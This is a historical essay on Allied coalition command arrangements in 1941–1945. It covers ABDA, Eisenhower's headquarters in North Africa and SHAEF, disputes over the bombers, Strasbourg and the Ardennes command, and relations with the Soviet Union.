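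The State Department minutes of the session describe a common pool of munitions and a civilian-chaired board that would work as a subcommittee of the chiefs in Washington and London. At Hopkins's suggestion, civilian members could take a dispute to Roosevelt and Churchill. Churchill reluctantly accepted the arrangement for one month, and it lasted until the end of the war.

Another board was responsible for merchant shipping. The US Maritime Commission would exercise its executive power in coordination with the British Minister of War Transport. The chiefs therefore had less control over ships than over weapons, although a shortage of ships was already limiting their plans. At Arcadia the planners calculated that they could not land in North Africa and relieve the British troops in Iceland and Ireland at the same time.

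### Wavell's command

Wavell's area, called ABDA after the Americans, British, Dutch and Australians who fought in it, stretched from Burma through Malaya and the Dutch East Indies to the Philippines. Under the State Department's *Directive to the Supreme Commander in the ABDA Area*, he could assign strategic missions, decide where to put reinforcements, and form task forces from several nations under an officer of any nationality. The copy in *Directive to the Supreme Commander, ABDA Area, 3 January 1942* leaves out the words about assigning missions, probably by mistake, since the sentence makes little sense without them.

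Wavell's authority had considerable limits. He could not move a government's land forces out of its own territory without the consent of that government or its local commander. He had to work through national commanders, and he could not interfere in their administration or their communication with their governments. Except in urgent need, he could not break up a national contingent and attach its small units to other contingents. In NATO's later terms, his authority was closer to operational control (OPCON) than to operational command (OPCOM). A government could also substantially reduce its forces in the area if it gave Wavell and the other governments timely notice.

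Each government would make Wavell's orders binding by telling its commanders to treat them as the government's own orders, provided they conformed to the directive. A Dutch admiral who defied Wavell would then be disobeying the Dutch government, which could punish him.

The directive also gave each of Wavell's immediate subordinates the right to appeal to his own government before carrying out an order, if he thought it would endanger his country's interests more than the general situation justified. He first had to put his objections to Wavell, then tell him of the appeal and send him a copy. The grounds were broader than those agreed at Beauvais in 1918, because "national interests" could cover a colony or a port as well as an army. The procedure was also clearer, because an officer now knew he could wait for an answer before obeying.

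Wavell had little time to use these powers. By the end of December the Japanese had invaded the Philippines, Burma and the Dutch East Indies and were overrunning Malaya. Wavell took command in mid-January. Singapore surrendered on 15 February, and the Allies dissolved the command ten days later.

The design of the command probably made little difference to the outcome, because even full freedom to move every unit would not have given Wavell an air force in time. A memorandum for Roosevelt, attached to the minutes of 25 December in *The Arcadia Conference*, lists the American combat forces then in Australia. They had 18 fighters, 52 dive bombers and 28 field guns, with only 500 shells for the guns until about 8 January. The US Army had allocated 333 fighters, but most were still on their way or waiting for ships, and nobody knew when all the ground crews would arrive.

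Wavell's area was badly drawn. The British had recently moved Burma to their Indian command because it protected India, but the chiefs put it under Wavell because it was China's supply route. He therefore had to defend Burma and Java at once, with very little to send to either. The limits on moving troops might have mattered more in a longer campaign, but the Japanese were advancing faster than reinforcements could arrive.

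Marshall wanted ABDA mainly as a precedent for unified command, and had never promised that it would stop the Japanese. As a precedent, it worked. In March 1942 the American and British governments divided the world into three areas. The Americans took responsibility for the Pacific, the British for the Middle and Far East, and both for Europe and the Atlantic. The *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the Pacific Ocean Area* left grand strategy there to the Combined Chiefs and operations to the American chiefs, who sent their orders through King. MacArthur became supreme commander in the neighbouring south-west Pacific. The *Directive to the Supreme Commander in the Southwest Pacific Area* (1942) barred him from directly commanding any national force, so on paper he had to act through subordinates even with American troops.

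### Governments without a seat

The Dominions, the Netherlands, China and France had no seat among the Combined Chiefs. For ABDA, the British government was supposed to obtain the views and agreement of the Dutch and the Dominions in London and include them in its telegrams to Washington. Dutch and Dominion representatives in Washington might hear about developments, but official consultation could take place only in London. If Australia disagreed with a plan, it first had to persuade the British to press its objection.

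Britain and the United States largely settled Wavell's directive between themselves, although it began with a statement that the four ABDA governments had agreed to it. According to the State Department minutes, Admiral Frederick Horne suggested on 29 December that the two powers establish the command at once and present the others with a "fait accompli". Pound answered that Churchill had already telegraphed Australia and New Zealand, so a long delay was unlikely. The Dutch objected to the arrangements for higher direction, and the British drafted amendments to satisfy them. The minutes show that the Dutch had not yet accepted the amendments on 10 January, the day Wavell was formally appointed.

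Nobody consulted China's leader, Chiang Kai-shek, about the command, although he was already angry that the British in Burma had taken American supplies intended for him. Marshall drafted a message to reach him before the public announcement, so that he would not resent being left out. The chiefs had suggested that Indochina and Thailand should belong to a Chinese theatre, so they also kept both out of Wavell's area.

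Germany had defeated France in 1940, and the French empire was divided between the Vichy government and the Free French. France had no seat on the Combined Chiefs of Staff, even when the Allies planned to land in French North Africa. According to the Marshall Foundation, by the end of the war France and other countries were demanding a place.

The British had a reasonable military argument for the small body, since a council of five or six governments would have been slower and the Allies were losing territory by the day in January 1942. But the Dutch and the Australians were asked to risk their land and soldiers under a strategy they had little part in making. The right of appeal gave them some protection because their commanders could use it to delay an order, but it did not let them propose a better one.

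### Eisenhower's headquarters and General Anderson

Eisenhower commanded the landings in French North Africa in November 1942 and set up Allied Force Headquarters, which became the model for later Allied commands. He wrote that unity of command in earlier coalitions had been a "pious aspiration" that hid jealousies between nations and services. To avoid this, he mixed British and American officers in every section of his staff, whereas Foch's staff had been French. A British officer might prepare orders for American troops, and officers of both nations worked on a plan before it reached Eisenhower.

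Before the landings, Eisenhower had to settle what General Kenneth Anderson, commander of the British First Army, could do if he objected to an order. The British chiefs had copied their instructions to Anderson from those given to Haig and to later British generals serving under foreign commanders. Eisenhower asked Churchill and the chiefs for wording that treated the Allied force as a single body, and they rewrote the clause on objections.

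*The Coalition Command* places this exchange in 1943, but its notes cite letters of October 1942. The earlier date must be right, because Anderson's army began landing in November 1942 and he needed to know before then the terms on which he would serve.

| Subject | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for appeal | An order appears to imperil any British troops in the Allied force | An order would create "a grave and exceptional situation" |
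| Troops mentioned | British troops, including those Anderson does not command | Any part of the Allied force |
| Limit on appealing | None stated | The appeal must not lose an opportunity or endanger any part of the Allied force |
| Notice to Eisenhower | None stated | Anderson must tell him first and give his reasons |
| Where the appeal goes | The War Office in London | The War Office in London |

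The first version made Anderson responsible for protecting British soldiers throughout the Allied force, including those under another general's command. He could have halted an attack simply because it endangered British troops, as almost any attack would. Under the revision, that danger was no longer a sufficient reason to appeal, and he had to consider how an appeal might affect the Americans beside him. Telling Eisenhower first would also give Eisenhower a chance to explain or change the order.

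Anderson could still appeal to London, and he still judged for himself whether the situation was grave enough. He also had to judge whether appealing would mean losing an opportunity. Almost any delay during a battle might mean that, so a conscientious general would have found it hard to appeal except against a plan made well in advance. Eisenhower was satisfied and sent the text to the War Department as a model for similar cases.

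Even after the agreement on appeals, Eisenhower lacked a workable chain of command at the front. Morris (2015), in *The Evolution of the Combined Allied Headquarters in the North African Theater*, blames the early trouble on the lack of a single land commander and a single air commander. The Allies had landed in three essentially national task forces. When the advance into Tunisia slowed, Eisenhower hurried American units forward, and parts of five American divisions ended up under British command. But Anderson could only coordinate the land forces as a whole, not command them. The British and American air forces reported separately to Eisenhower, who was also busy with French politics in Algiers. French troops remained outside the Allied chain of command.

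On 14 February 1943 the Germans attacked the Americans in Tunisia, beginning the battle of Kasserine Pass. Two days earlier Orlando Ward, commander of the US 1st Armored Division, had told a subordinate that he no longer had a command and could not give him orders. Once the attack began, Anderson ordered the American corps commander to restore the situation, but the corps commander withdrew what was left of the division. Anderson sent a British brigadier to coordinate the defence, and the next day Eisenhower sent an American general to take over the corps. The Allies eventually held, but the Americans suffered more than 6,000 casualties.

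Morris makes a good case that the command arrangements caused much of this confusion. It is less clear that they caused the defeat, because the American corps was largely untested, and rain and mud had given the Germans and Italians time to bring in reinforcements. Eisenhower publicly blamed his own failure to put French troops under Allied command and his decision to let the American forces become dispersed.

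General Sir Harold Alexander, who was about to take command of the ground forces, found British, French and American units mixed together with no plan. Eisenhower's reorganized headquarters had a land commander and an air commander, each with operational control over American, British and French forces. The integrated staff could now send its orders through a single chain of command for each service.

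British commanders also continued to report directly to London. Eisenhower complained that the British chiefs interfered in details that Americans left to the commander in the field, and the American chiefs tried to restrict the practice. Churchill refused to give it up, arguing that a government could not simply tell a general to beat the enemy and wait to see what happened, because the general might not be good enough for the job.

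## 1944 to 1945: SHAEF's written powers and the disputes that tested them

In mid-January 1944, Eisenhower took command of the Allied forces for the invasion of north-west Europe, but he had no written orders for nearly a month. The Combined Chiefs of Staff (CCS) had been arguing over a draft directive since 30 October 1943, before the Allies had chosen him. They agreed on a text on 11 February and issued it the next day. On 13 February he formally took charge of SHAEF, the Supreme Headquarters, Allied Expeditionary Force.

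### The directive of 12 February 1944

The British chiefs knew that the supreme commander would be an American and that most of his direct subordinates would be British. According to *The Coalition Command*, they therefore wanted to define his task precisely and give broad powers to his land, sea and air commanders. This also suited the usual British practice of running joint operations through a committee in which no service controlled the others. One Royal Air Force proposal would have had these three commanders run the operations while Eisenhower's staff dealt mainly with political questions between the Allies.

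The American chiefs wanted the supreme commander to have "absolute unity of command" over all three services. In October 1943 they objected even to the CCS issuing directives to his subordinates, which they thought was his job. They wanted him to have more authority than the British would have given one of their own generals.

On 5 January 1944 the British submitted a draft that listed the duties of each subordinate commander. Frederick Morgan, the British general who had planned the invasion before Eisenhower's appointment, sided with the Americans. He thought that listing the ground commander's powers would embarrass Eisenhower later, and wanted the directive to name only the troops. The table shows how the main disagreements ended.

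| Subject | British position | American position | Final directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Secure lodgments from which to attack towards Germany | Strike at the heart of Germany and destroy its forces | Operations aimed at the heart of Germany and the destruction of its forces, "in conjunction with the other United Nations" |
| Subordinate commanders | List their duties in appendices | Treat the appendices only as guidance | No lists |
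| Strategic bombers | Lend Eisenhower those supporting the invasion, but keep full control of RAF Bomber Command | Put some or all of both countries' bombers under him | Postponed |

The Americans feared that the word "lodgments" meant a beachhead in France while the main effort went on elsewhere. The British thought it unrealistic to tell forty divisions to destroy the German army. Mentioning the other United Nations, which included the Soviet Union, made that aim acceptable to both.

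The directive made Eisenhower responsible to the CCS but did not define his command, which he was to exercise "generally in accordance with the diagram" in an appendix. In Britain, the British service ministries and the US War and Navy Departments remained responsible for supplying their own forces. Eisenhower coordinated supply only on the continent. He could recommend changes to the sabotage and propaganda already under way in occupied Europe but could not order them. The CCS would decide the scope and timing of a landing in southern France. They promised him further instructions on relations with Allied governments and on civil government in liberated countries.

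Pogue's *The Coalition Command* holds that Eisenhower had good reason to be pleased with such general terms, because they left him free to run his command as he liked. But they also gave him little to cite when somebody challenged an order. The British, in turn, had no clear procedure for challenging one. General Anderson had a written right of appeal in North Africa, but Churchill's military assistant, Sir Hastings Ismay, later recalled no similar instructions for Sir Bernard Montgomery, who led the British army group in 1944. The British raised objections through the chiefs of staff, through Churchill, or directly with Eisenhower, who lunched with Churchill every week.

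### Who commanded the heavy bombers

Two bomber forces in Britain, RAF Bomber Command under Sir Arthur Harris and the US Strategic Air Forces under General Carl Spaatz, were already bombing Germany and could also help the invasion. Spaatz had said in 1943 that bombing might make an invasion unnecessary, and Harris apparently agreed. Pogue's chapter *SHAEF's Air Problems, January-June 1944* adds that bomber commanders of both countries distrusted Sir Trafford Leigh-Mallory, SHAEF's air commander, whose war experience was with fighters.

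Eisenhower first tried patient explanation, but by the end of February he was insisting. He argued that the Americans had promised him their bombers and that he could not face the US chiefs if the British withheld a smaller force. If the British wanted anything less than an all-out effort, he said, he would "simply have to go home". Churchill then said he would accept whatever Eisenhower and Portal, the head of the RAF, agreed on. Eisenhower offered to direct the bombers through his deputy, Sir Arthur Tedder, a British airman he had worked with in the Mediterranean, which would keep them out of Leigh-Mallory's control. On 9 March Portal produced a draft that Eisenhower called "exactly what we want".

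The American chiefs were less satisfied because the draft referred to supervising the bombers and they wanted the word "command". Eisenhower had approved the draft and written parts of it, but their protest made him worry that his authority was in doubt. On 22 March he wrote a memorandum saying that he would ask to be relieved unless the matter was settled at once. He seems never to have shown it to anyone, so it cannot have influenced the result. On 7 April the CCS settled on "direction", and a week later the bombers came under Eisenhower. Five months had passed since the chiefs first postponed the question, and the invasion was less than eight weeks away.

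"Direction" came with two reservations. The CCS could give the bombers other tasks, and the British chiefs could intervene if the defence of Britain required it. The British used theirs almost immediately, asking that attacks on the sites from which Germany was preparing to launch flying bombs and rockets take priority over everything except the main bombing offensive against Germany. According to Leigh-Mallory, these attacks did not interfere with his preparations for the invasion.

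Eisenhower's threat in February helped because the Americans had already committed their own bombers. Tedder was just as useful, since the British could hand their force to an American headquarters and still have one of their own airmen directing it. After the landings, Eisenhower mostly let the bomber commanders choose their own targets. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, describes the arrangement as flexible and based on mutual esteem, which mattered more than a clear place in the chain of command. The same history calls the authority of Leigh-Mallory's advanced headquarters "more nominal than real", because the British and American tactical commanders settled matters between themselves.

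### Bombing the French railways

Eisenhower wanted the bombers mainly to attack the railways that would carry German reserves to Normandy. Solly Zuckerman, a scientist advising the Allied air staff, had designed the plan. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that he had based it mainly on the bombing of railways in the Mediterranean. It targeted the repair yards and signalling systems on which a whole network depended, because the Germans could quickly replace broken track. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first attacks took place in early March, while the Allies were still arguing about the plan.

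Spaatz wanted to attack Germany's synthetic oil plants instead. He doubted that the railway attacks would stop German reserves in time, and expected the loss of oil to weaken Germany on every front. At a conference on 25 March, Tedder answered that the only test at that point was whether a target would help the troops get ashore and stay there. Eisenhower agreed, and said that even a small reduction in German rail traffic would justify the railway plan if nobody had a better one.

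The War Cabinet had a more serious objection, which was that the bombing could cause heavy casualties. In 1940 it had forbidden attacks in occupied countries where inaccurate bombing might seriously damage a populated area. The Ministry of Home Security now estimated that the plan would cause 80,000 to 160,000 casualties, about a quarter of them deaths. On 3 April the cabinet took "a grave and on the whole an adverse view" of the plan. Churchill passed these doubts to Eisenhower, who reminded him that the Allies had accepted the risks of the invasion partly because they had such powerful air forces.

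The War Cabinet still controlled the choice of targets in France, even after Eisenhower had taken over the bombers. In mid-April Leigh-Mallory reported that he had asked for 27 targets and received 14, only five without restrictions. SHAEF issued a longer list, then withdrew it on 29 April. The cabinet wanted the American air forces to prepare a different plan that would kill no more than 100 people per target, and Churchill sent this suggestion to Roosevelt and Eisenhower.

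Eisenhower refused to give way. Roughly three months after the air staff formally presented the plan, he obtained Churchill's reluctant consent with Portal's help, provided that casualties in the occupied countries stayed below 10,000. A week before the invasion, Churchill was still complaining to Tedder that he was "piling up an awful load of hate".

The French had the least say in the bombing, although they were most at risk from it. De Gaulle's French Committee of National Liberation asked to be consulted on targets and suggested that it take control of the bombing, a suggestion nobody at SHAEF took seriously. In May Eisenhower's chief of staff, Walter Bedell Smith, arranged for the French general Pierre Koenig to discuss the attacks with Tedder. To Smith's surprise, Koenig said that the French would accept twice the expected losses to be rid of the Germans.

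French rail traffic fell from 69 on 19 May to 38 on 9 June, on an index where the January and February level was 100. But airmen and historians have never agreed on which attacks did most of the damage. The strategic air forces credited the bombing of bridges, which took only 4,400 tons of bombs, against 71,000 tons on rail centres. If they were right, the less effective half of the campaign used up much of Eisenhower's political credit and killed many French people. He argued to Churchill mainly that no better plan existed. That was probably a fair reading of the advice he had in March, when Tedder believed that attacks on bridges would need far too many bombs.

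### The landing in southern France

The directive told Eisenhower to expect a landing in southern France at about the time of his own invasion. Pogue (1954), in *The Supreme Command*, divides the dispute over this landing into two phases. In spring 1944 the Allies did not have enough landing craft for two invasions, so the CCS postponed the southern one. By June the British wanted to cancel it and keep its divisions fighting in Italy. Eisenhower and the American chiefs wanted the port of Marseille to bring more American and French divisions into the battle.

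Eisenhower could recommend the landing but not order it, because the directive reserved the decision to the CCS, where the two countries' chiefs could not agree. Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, who refused to change the plan, and at the beginning of July the British gave way without changing their minds. In August, with the ships almost ready to sail, Churchill pressed Eisenhower to send the force to Brittany instead, but Eisenhower turned him down.

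The troops landed on 15 August, ten weeks after the landings in Normandy. The shortage of landing craft probably caused more of this delay than the argument did. The force advanced nearly 400 miles up the Rhône valley and met the armies from Normandy on 11 September, according to the U.S. Army. Four days later, command of the force passed from the British commander in the Mediterranean to Eisenhower, as the directive had provided.

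The Americans prevailed because, by the summer of 1944, the British depended on American troops and shipping in every theatre in Europe. The British could hardly use their veto to make the Americans fight in Italy.

### Two American armies for Montgomery

Montgomery directed all Allied ground forces during the first weeks in Normandy, although he never had the title of ground commander. Eisenhower could end the arrangement whenever he chose, and on 1 September 1944 he took direct control of the ground forces. From then on Montgomery commanded the British and Canadians in the north, and General Omar Bradley, to their south, commanded the largest American army group.

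On 16 December the Germans attacked Bradley's front in the Ardennes, the wooded hills of Belgium and Luxembourg. In *The Ardennes Counteroffensive*, part of his report on the campaign, Eisenhower wrote that the attack was aimed "above all, at the will of the Allied Command". Within three days the attack threatened to cut Bradley's forces in two. Bradley was in Luxembourg City, south of the German advance, and his First and Ninth Armies were north of it. His headquarters had been out of close contact with the First Army for two days.

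On the evening of 19 December two British officers at SHAEF proposed giving Montgomery command of all American forces north of the Ardennes. Smith, an American, rejected the idea until they told him how poor Bradley's contact with the First Army was. He then agreed to recommend it to Eisenhower and telephoned Bradley. Bradley doubted the change was necessary and worried it would discredit the American command, but he admitted he would have agreed at once if Montgomery were American. He also conceded that Montgomery might use his British reserves more freely if he were responsible for the whole northern front. Eisenhower ordered the transfer the next day.

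This took less than 24 hours. The directive helped because it did not guarantee any army group commander particular troops or powers, so Eisenhower could move armies between them without asking the CCS. Having both nationalities on the staff also helped, because Eisenhower's American chief of staff already listened to the officers who made the proposal.

Montgomery used his new authority somewhat cautiously. He told SHAEF that he did not want to dismiss American generals himself, and Smith replied that Eisenhower would do it if necessary. When Montgomery considered giving up ground to form a reserve, Courtney Hodges, who commanded the First Army, objected, as did one of his corps commanders. The decision was eventually left to them, and they stayed where they were. Bradley had meanwhile written to urge Hodges not to give up useful ground, but added that he had no control over Hodges's army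 and that the letter was not an order.

The First Army returned to Bradley at midnight on 17 January, while the Ninth stayed with Montgomery for the advance to the Rhine. The quarrel over the transfer long outlasted the emergency. At a press conference on 7 January, Montgomery warmly praised the American soldier and appealed for loyalty to Eisenhower. But he also described how Eisenhower had put him in command of the whole northern front and how he had brought British troops into the battle "with a bang". Bradley and his staff were furious. By SHAEF's figures at the time, the Americans had suffered more than 75,000 of the roughly 77,000 Allied casualties in the battle. Eisenhower later said that no other incident in his time as an Allied commander had been so difficult to handle.

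### Montgomery's demand for a ground commander

Montgomery had argued for months for a single ground commander, and he thought the Ardennes had proved him right. He met Eisenhower at Hasselt in Belgium on 28 December, and the next day he wrote that Eisenhower's reliance on coordination between the army groups had already failed. He wanted all available offensive strength on the northern route to the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, with one man in control of that battle. In January the British chiefs added that Eisenhower was too busy with supply and politics to direct the ground fighting.

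This was close to Marshall's own 1941 argument that a single battle needs a single commander. Eisenhower replied that he was that commander, and that an additional headquarters would soon become involved in dividing up troops and supplies, which only he could do for the whole front. The British proposal would also have given the northern army group 45 to 50 American divisions and 14 British ones, and left the commander in the south with a purely defensive task.

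Marshall had seen the idea in the London newspapers, and on 30 December he told Eisenhower to make no concessions of any kind. Eisenhower drafted a letter to Montgomery offering to leave one American army under his command but nothing more. He warned that if they could not agree, they would have to take the dispute to the CCS, which would damage the goodwill that held the Allied force together. Montgomery's chief of staff, Francis de Guingand, had learned how angry people at SHAEF were, and he warned Montgomery that in a showdown Montgomery would be removed, not Eisenhower. On 31 December Montgomery promised his full cooperation.

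The British chiefs raised the matter again in January. By then Bradley had told Eisenhower he would ask to be relieved if placed under Montgomery. In February the chiefs suggested making Field Marshal Alexander Eisenhower's deputy. Eisenhower said he could accept a new deputy, but not another headquarters between himself and the army groups. Montgomery now supported Eisenhower, because he did not want anyone between them either. On 5 March, more than nine weeks after the meeting at Hasselt, Churchill agreed that the decision belonged to Eisenhower alone.

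The threat to take the dispute to the CCS was effectively a threat to make the British choose between Eisenhower and Montgomery, and by this stage of the war they would have had to choose Eisenhower. Eisenhower also benefited because the directive omitted the list of powers that the British had proposed for the ground commander. Without that list, Montgomery had to ask Eisenhower to give up some of his own authority, rather than ask for a post that already existed on paper.

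### The order to leave Strasbourg

In the same week, Eisenhower was trying to get a French city evacuated. The American general Jacob Devers led an army group of about eighteen divisions in Alsace, at the southern end of the front. Ten of them belonged to the First French Army under General Jean de Lattre de Tassigny. France had no seat on the CCS and had not helped to write Eisenhower's directive. The United States had recognized Charles de Gaulle's provisional government only on 23 October 1944, and even then the army's place in the coalition remained partly unresolved, according to Chemins de mémoire, a French government history site.

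French troops had liberated Strasbourg on 23 November. Germany had held the city from 1870 to 1918 and again from 1940, so losing it a third time would have been a political disaster for de Gaulle. *NORTHWIND*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, notes that giving it up without a fight might also have strengthened his Communist rivals in the French resistance.

Eisenhower had sound military reasons for leaving Strasbourg. The crisis in the Ardennes had drawn American divisions north, and the Seventh Army under Alexander Patch was holding a front of about 126 miles with six infantry divisions, with two armoured divisions in reserve. One of its corps occupied an exposed bulge near the German border. If the Germans took the pass at Saverne, about twenty miles behind the American lines, they could trap that corps. On 26 December Eisenhower ordered Devers to pull his main line back to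 the Vosges mountains and to release two divisions for a reserve. Strasbourg lay on the plain in front of the new line.

Americans were the first to resist the order to withdraw. Devers expected the Germans to attack well to the west of the bulge, and neither he nor Patch wanted to give up a strong position they felt sure they could hold. On 28 December Devers told Patch to prepare a series of fallback lines but set no dates for using them. On 31 December the Germans attacked down the Sarre valley, as Devers had expected, but sent more divisions through the wooded hills of the Low Vosges, where the American generals had not expected an attack. The next day Smith telephoned Devers angrily and told him to order the withdrawal at once.

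### De Gaulle's refusal

De Gaulle had learned of the planning on 28 December. Two days later his chief of staff, General Alphonse Juin, protested to SHAEF and offered three newly formed French divisions to help defend Strasbourg. On 1 January de Gaulle wrote to Eisenhower. He accepted that the Allies might have to leave the bulge, but said that French forces would defend the city "no matter what comes". The same day he ordered de Lattre to take over its defence if the Americans left.

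De Lattre now had incompatible orders. His army group was withdrawing to the Vosges, but his government was telling him to hold Strasbourg, which lay east of the mountains. He began planning to move the 3rd Algerian Division there without waiting for Devers. The city's French military governor, General Schwartz, refused to evacuate it without a direct order from the French government and warned Patch that the Germans would take terrible reprisals against the inhabitants.

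On the night of 2 January, Juin told Smith that France might withdraw its army from Eisenhower's command, a more serious threat than any British general had made. An appeal under the old clauses would have delayed an order while governments discussed it, but de Gaulle was threatening to remove more than half of Devers's divisions during a German offensive.

The two sides may have gone further. According to Theatrum Belli's *Janvier 1945*, a French account of the crisis, Eisenhower threatened to stop supplying the First French Army, and de Gaulle replied that he would close France's roads and railways to Allied supplies. The article gives no source for either threat. Both were plausible because the French army depended on American equipment and every Allied army in France depended on French transport, but carrying out either threat would have badly hurt the side that made it.

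De Gaulle also appealed to Roosevelt and Churchill. Roosevelt refused to get involved, saying this was a military question for Eisenhower. Churchill flew to Eisenhower's headquarters at Versailles on 3 January.

That morning Eisenhower and his staff were still planning to withdraw. They discussed the possibility of evacuating more than 100,000 people and of reprisals against 300,000 to 400,000 in the wider area. They also recognized that France might break with the Allies. By the afternoon Eisenhower had decided on a smaller withdrawal that would take the exposed corps out of the bulge but keep its right flank extending towards Strasbourg. De Gaulle accepted this when they met, and French troops took over the defence of the city.

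The compromise came eight days after Eisenhower's first order. The last few hours were the most dangerous, because the armies in Alsace received several contradictory sets of instructions, and for part of one day almost nobody was defending Strasbourg. On 5 January German troops crossed the Rhine about ten miles north of the city, and two days later others attacked from the south, but the Germans never retook it. Chemins de mémoire's *The liberation of Strasbourg* reports heavy losses in one French division and says that the front north of the city stabilised only on 22 January, some fifteen kilometres away.

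### Who changed Eisenhower's mind?

French accounts tend to give Churchill the credit. Chemins de mémoire's *The liberation and defence of Strasbourg* says he intervened to resolve the crisis. In Theatrum Belli's account, Juin asked Churchill to come, and Churchill pleaded for Strasbourg at the meeting while de Gaulle sat in silence.

American evidence suggests that Churchill played a smaller part. According to *NORTHWIND*, Eisenhower seems to have reversed the order just before the conference. He told Marshall three days later that Churchill's presence had been a coincidence, and by his account Churchill approved the new plan without joining the discussion with de Gaulle. Churchill said in 1949 that he had flown to France because of de Gaulle's appeal. Both men had reasons to describe the events as they did. Eisenhower would not have wanted Marshall to think that a British prime minister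 could change his orders, and Churchill was speaking as he accepted an award from the city of Strasbourg for having saved it.

Eisenhower gave the most convincing explanation in a letter to Churchill in November 1945. He wrote that de Gaulle had persuaded him that the political consequences of leaving would disrupt the areas behind the front, and that this would far outweigh the benefit of one or two extra divisions in reserve. Churchill may well have made it easier to back down, but Eisenhower's reasoning would have been the same without him, because the Allied armies could not fight in Alsace with a hostile France behind them.

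France's control of the territory where Eisenhower's troops were operating settled this dispute, rather than the directive or American predominance. France provided a minority of those troops and had no vote on strategy. Personal trust played little part, though relations recovered quickly. Later in January Eisenhower placed an American corps under de Lattre to help clear the last German pocket in Alsace, which they did by 9 February.

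Theatrum Belli compares the crisis with another in April 1945, when a French division occupied Stuttgart, which lay in the American zone. The article argues that such clashes are often unavoidable, and that only politicians can settle them unless each country has someone on the spot to protect its interests. It traces a French practice to this lesson. Since the NATO operations in the Balkans, a senior French general on the multinational staff has also served as France's representative, with secret personal instructions from the chief of the French armed forces.

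### Did Eisenhower compromise too much?

At the time, many officers on the staffs of Bradley and Patton complained that SHAEF listened too much to Montgomery, while some of Montgomery's officers complained that Bradley and Patton had more influence there. Bradley later treated the transfer of his armies as a sign of nervousness at SHAEF.

The US Army's historians are more critical of the order to leave Strasbourg than of the decision to change it. *NORTHWIND* suggests that after the surprise in the Ardennes Eisenhower "may have simply become too cautious", and that he was then unwilling to reverse himself when the German attack fell elsewhere. *Prelude to Victory*, another volume in the series, gives this view some support. It says the outcome in the Ardennes was no longer in question by 3 January, so he needed the extra reserve much less than he had a week earlier. The French may therefore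 have saved him from a mistake. But he had given the order on 26 December, when nobody could be sure how the Ardennes battle would end.

In his book on Devers, Colley makes the broader charge that Eisenhower was too cautious. According to Schweitzer Online's summary of *Decision at Strasbourg*, Eisenhower stopped Devers from crossing the Rhine near Strasbourg in late 1944, and a crossing might have ended the war months earlier and saved thousands of American lives. This charge is much harder to judge. Several generals, including Patton, thought the attack would probably have succeeded, but they did not have to supply it or deal with the German reserves that later attacked in the Ardennes.

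Others think compromise was a large part of the job. David Eisenhower, the general's grandson, argued that the general's wartime decisions were far more political than people had thought, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Pogue calls the coalition "perhaps the most successful in history". In *The Coalition Command* he attributes its quarrels mainly to real differences of national interest and strategy, which a tougher commander could not have resolved by giving orders.

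The disputes of 1944 and 1945 mostly support Pogue. Eisenhower refused Churchill over Brittany and Montgomery over the ground command, and both times he had the American government behind him and could expect the British to keep fighting. He had no such assurance about the French at Strasbourg. By conceding, he gave up a shorter line and a reserve he turned out not to need, but kept ten divisions and the use of the French railways. He deserves some blame for the timing. Juin had protested on 30 December, and Patch had warned Devers of the political danger even earlier, but Eisenhower's staff seem to have examined the danger closely only on the morning of 3 January, when American troops already had orders to leave.

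## 1937 to 1945: rivals who fought a common enemy without a common command

Eisenhower's directive was to attack Germany alongside the Soviet Union, but it gave him no authority over Soviet troops and no direct contact with their commanders. Under paragraph 7 of the directive, which *The Coalition Command* prints in full, the Combined Chiefs of Staff (CCS) would give him the information about Soviet operations that he needed to time his own.

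The Combined Chiefs of Staff (CCS) had no Soviet member. *British-American Plans and Soviet Expectations*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, calls the Soviet Union a "half-ally". After each major conference, the Americans and British told Moscow roughly what they had decided and when it could expect a "second front". This was to be an invasion of western Europe that would draw German divisions away from the east. The expected date slipped from 1942 to 1943 and then to 1944. In mid-1943 the Soviet government recalled its ambassadors from London and Washington. There is slight evidence that it considered a separate peace with Germany that summer.

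### Supplies without conditions

The Western Allies shared supplies with the Soviet Union far more readily than they shared plans. Ships carried about 4.8 million long tons of cargo from the Americas to the Soviet Union in 1943, almost twice as much as in 1942. By the end of that year, more than 28,000 American soldiers were working on the supply route through Iran.

Soviet officials would not even talk freely about how American equipment performed in combat. In January 1943 a US Army planning committee proposed continuing the aid only if the Soviet Union "takes us into her confidence". Some officers later wanted the next supply agreement to give American attachés in the Soviet Union the same access that Soviet attachés had in the United States. Marshall thought this unwise, and the White House refused to use aid for bargaining, so the agreement of October 1943 left it out. The officers had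 a fair complaint but little leverage, because the aid kept the Soviet army fighting, and if the Americans had stopped it they would have faced more Germans themselves.

The Soviet Union was reluctant to admit American troops. During the siege of Stalingrad, the Americans offered to send a group of heavy bombers to bases in the Caucasus. The Soviets wanted the aircraft but not the crews, and Marshall objected that the bombers would be out of action for too long while Soviet airmen learned to use them. Stalin also turned down an American survey of Siberian airfields that US bombers might need if the Soviet Union went to war with Japan. He told Roosevelt that "Russian military objects can be inspected only by Russian inspectors".

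### The bargain at Tehran

In October 1943 the Americans set up a military mission in Moscow under Major General John Deane. According to Literary Hub's *Vodka Shots with Stalin*, the only thing the Soviets wanted from the Allied conference there that month was a promise of the second front. Roosevelt and Churchill gave them that promise at Tehran a few weeks later.

On 1 December the three leaders initialled a one-page text, reproduced in the State Department's *The Military Agreement*. They "agreed" that their staffs would keep in close touch and prepare a joint plan to deceive the Germans. But they only "took note" of the two offensives that mattered most, recording them as each side's stated intentions. These were Overlord, the invasion of northern France, and a Soviet attack "at about the same time", meant to stop Germany from moving troops west.

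A Soviet draft telegram of 10 December 1943, available from LSE, presents this as a success for Stalin. It claims that Churchill and Roosevelt committed to a definite month "after pressure from our side", but omits the month for secrecy. By then Roosevelt had also told Stalin who would command the invasion, according to a State Department note on the conference. The table compares what the leaders said at Tehran with what followed.

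| Tehran, 1 December 1943 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Overlord during May 1944 | The Allies landed on 6 June |
| A landing in southern France in conjunction with it, as strong as the supply of landing craft allowed | The Allies landed on 15 August |
| A Soviet offensive at about the same time as Overlord | The offensive began about two weeks after the Normandy landings |
| Close contact between the three staffs | Contact ran mainly through the missions in Moscow, and the CCS let Eisenhower send officers to Stalin only in late December 1944 |

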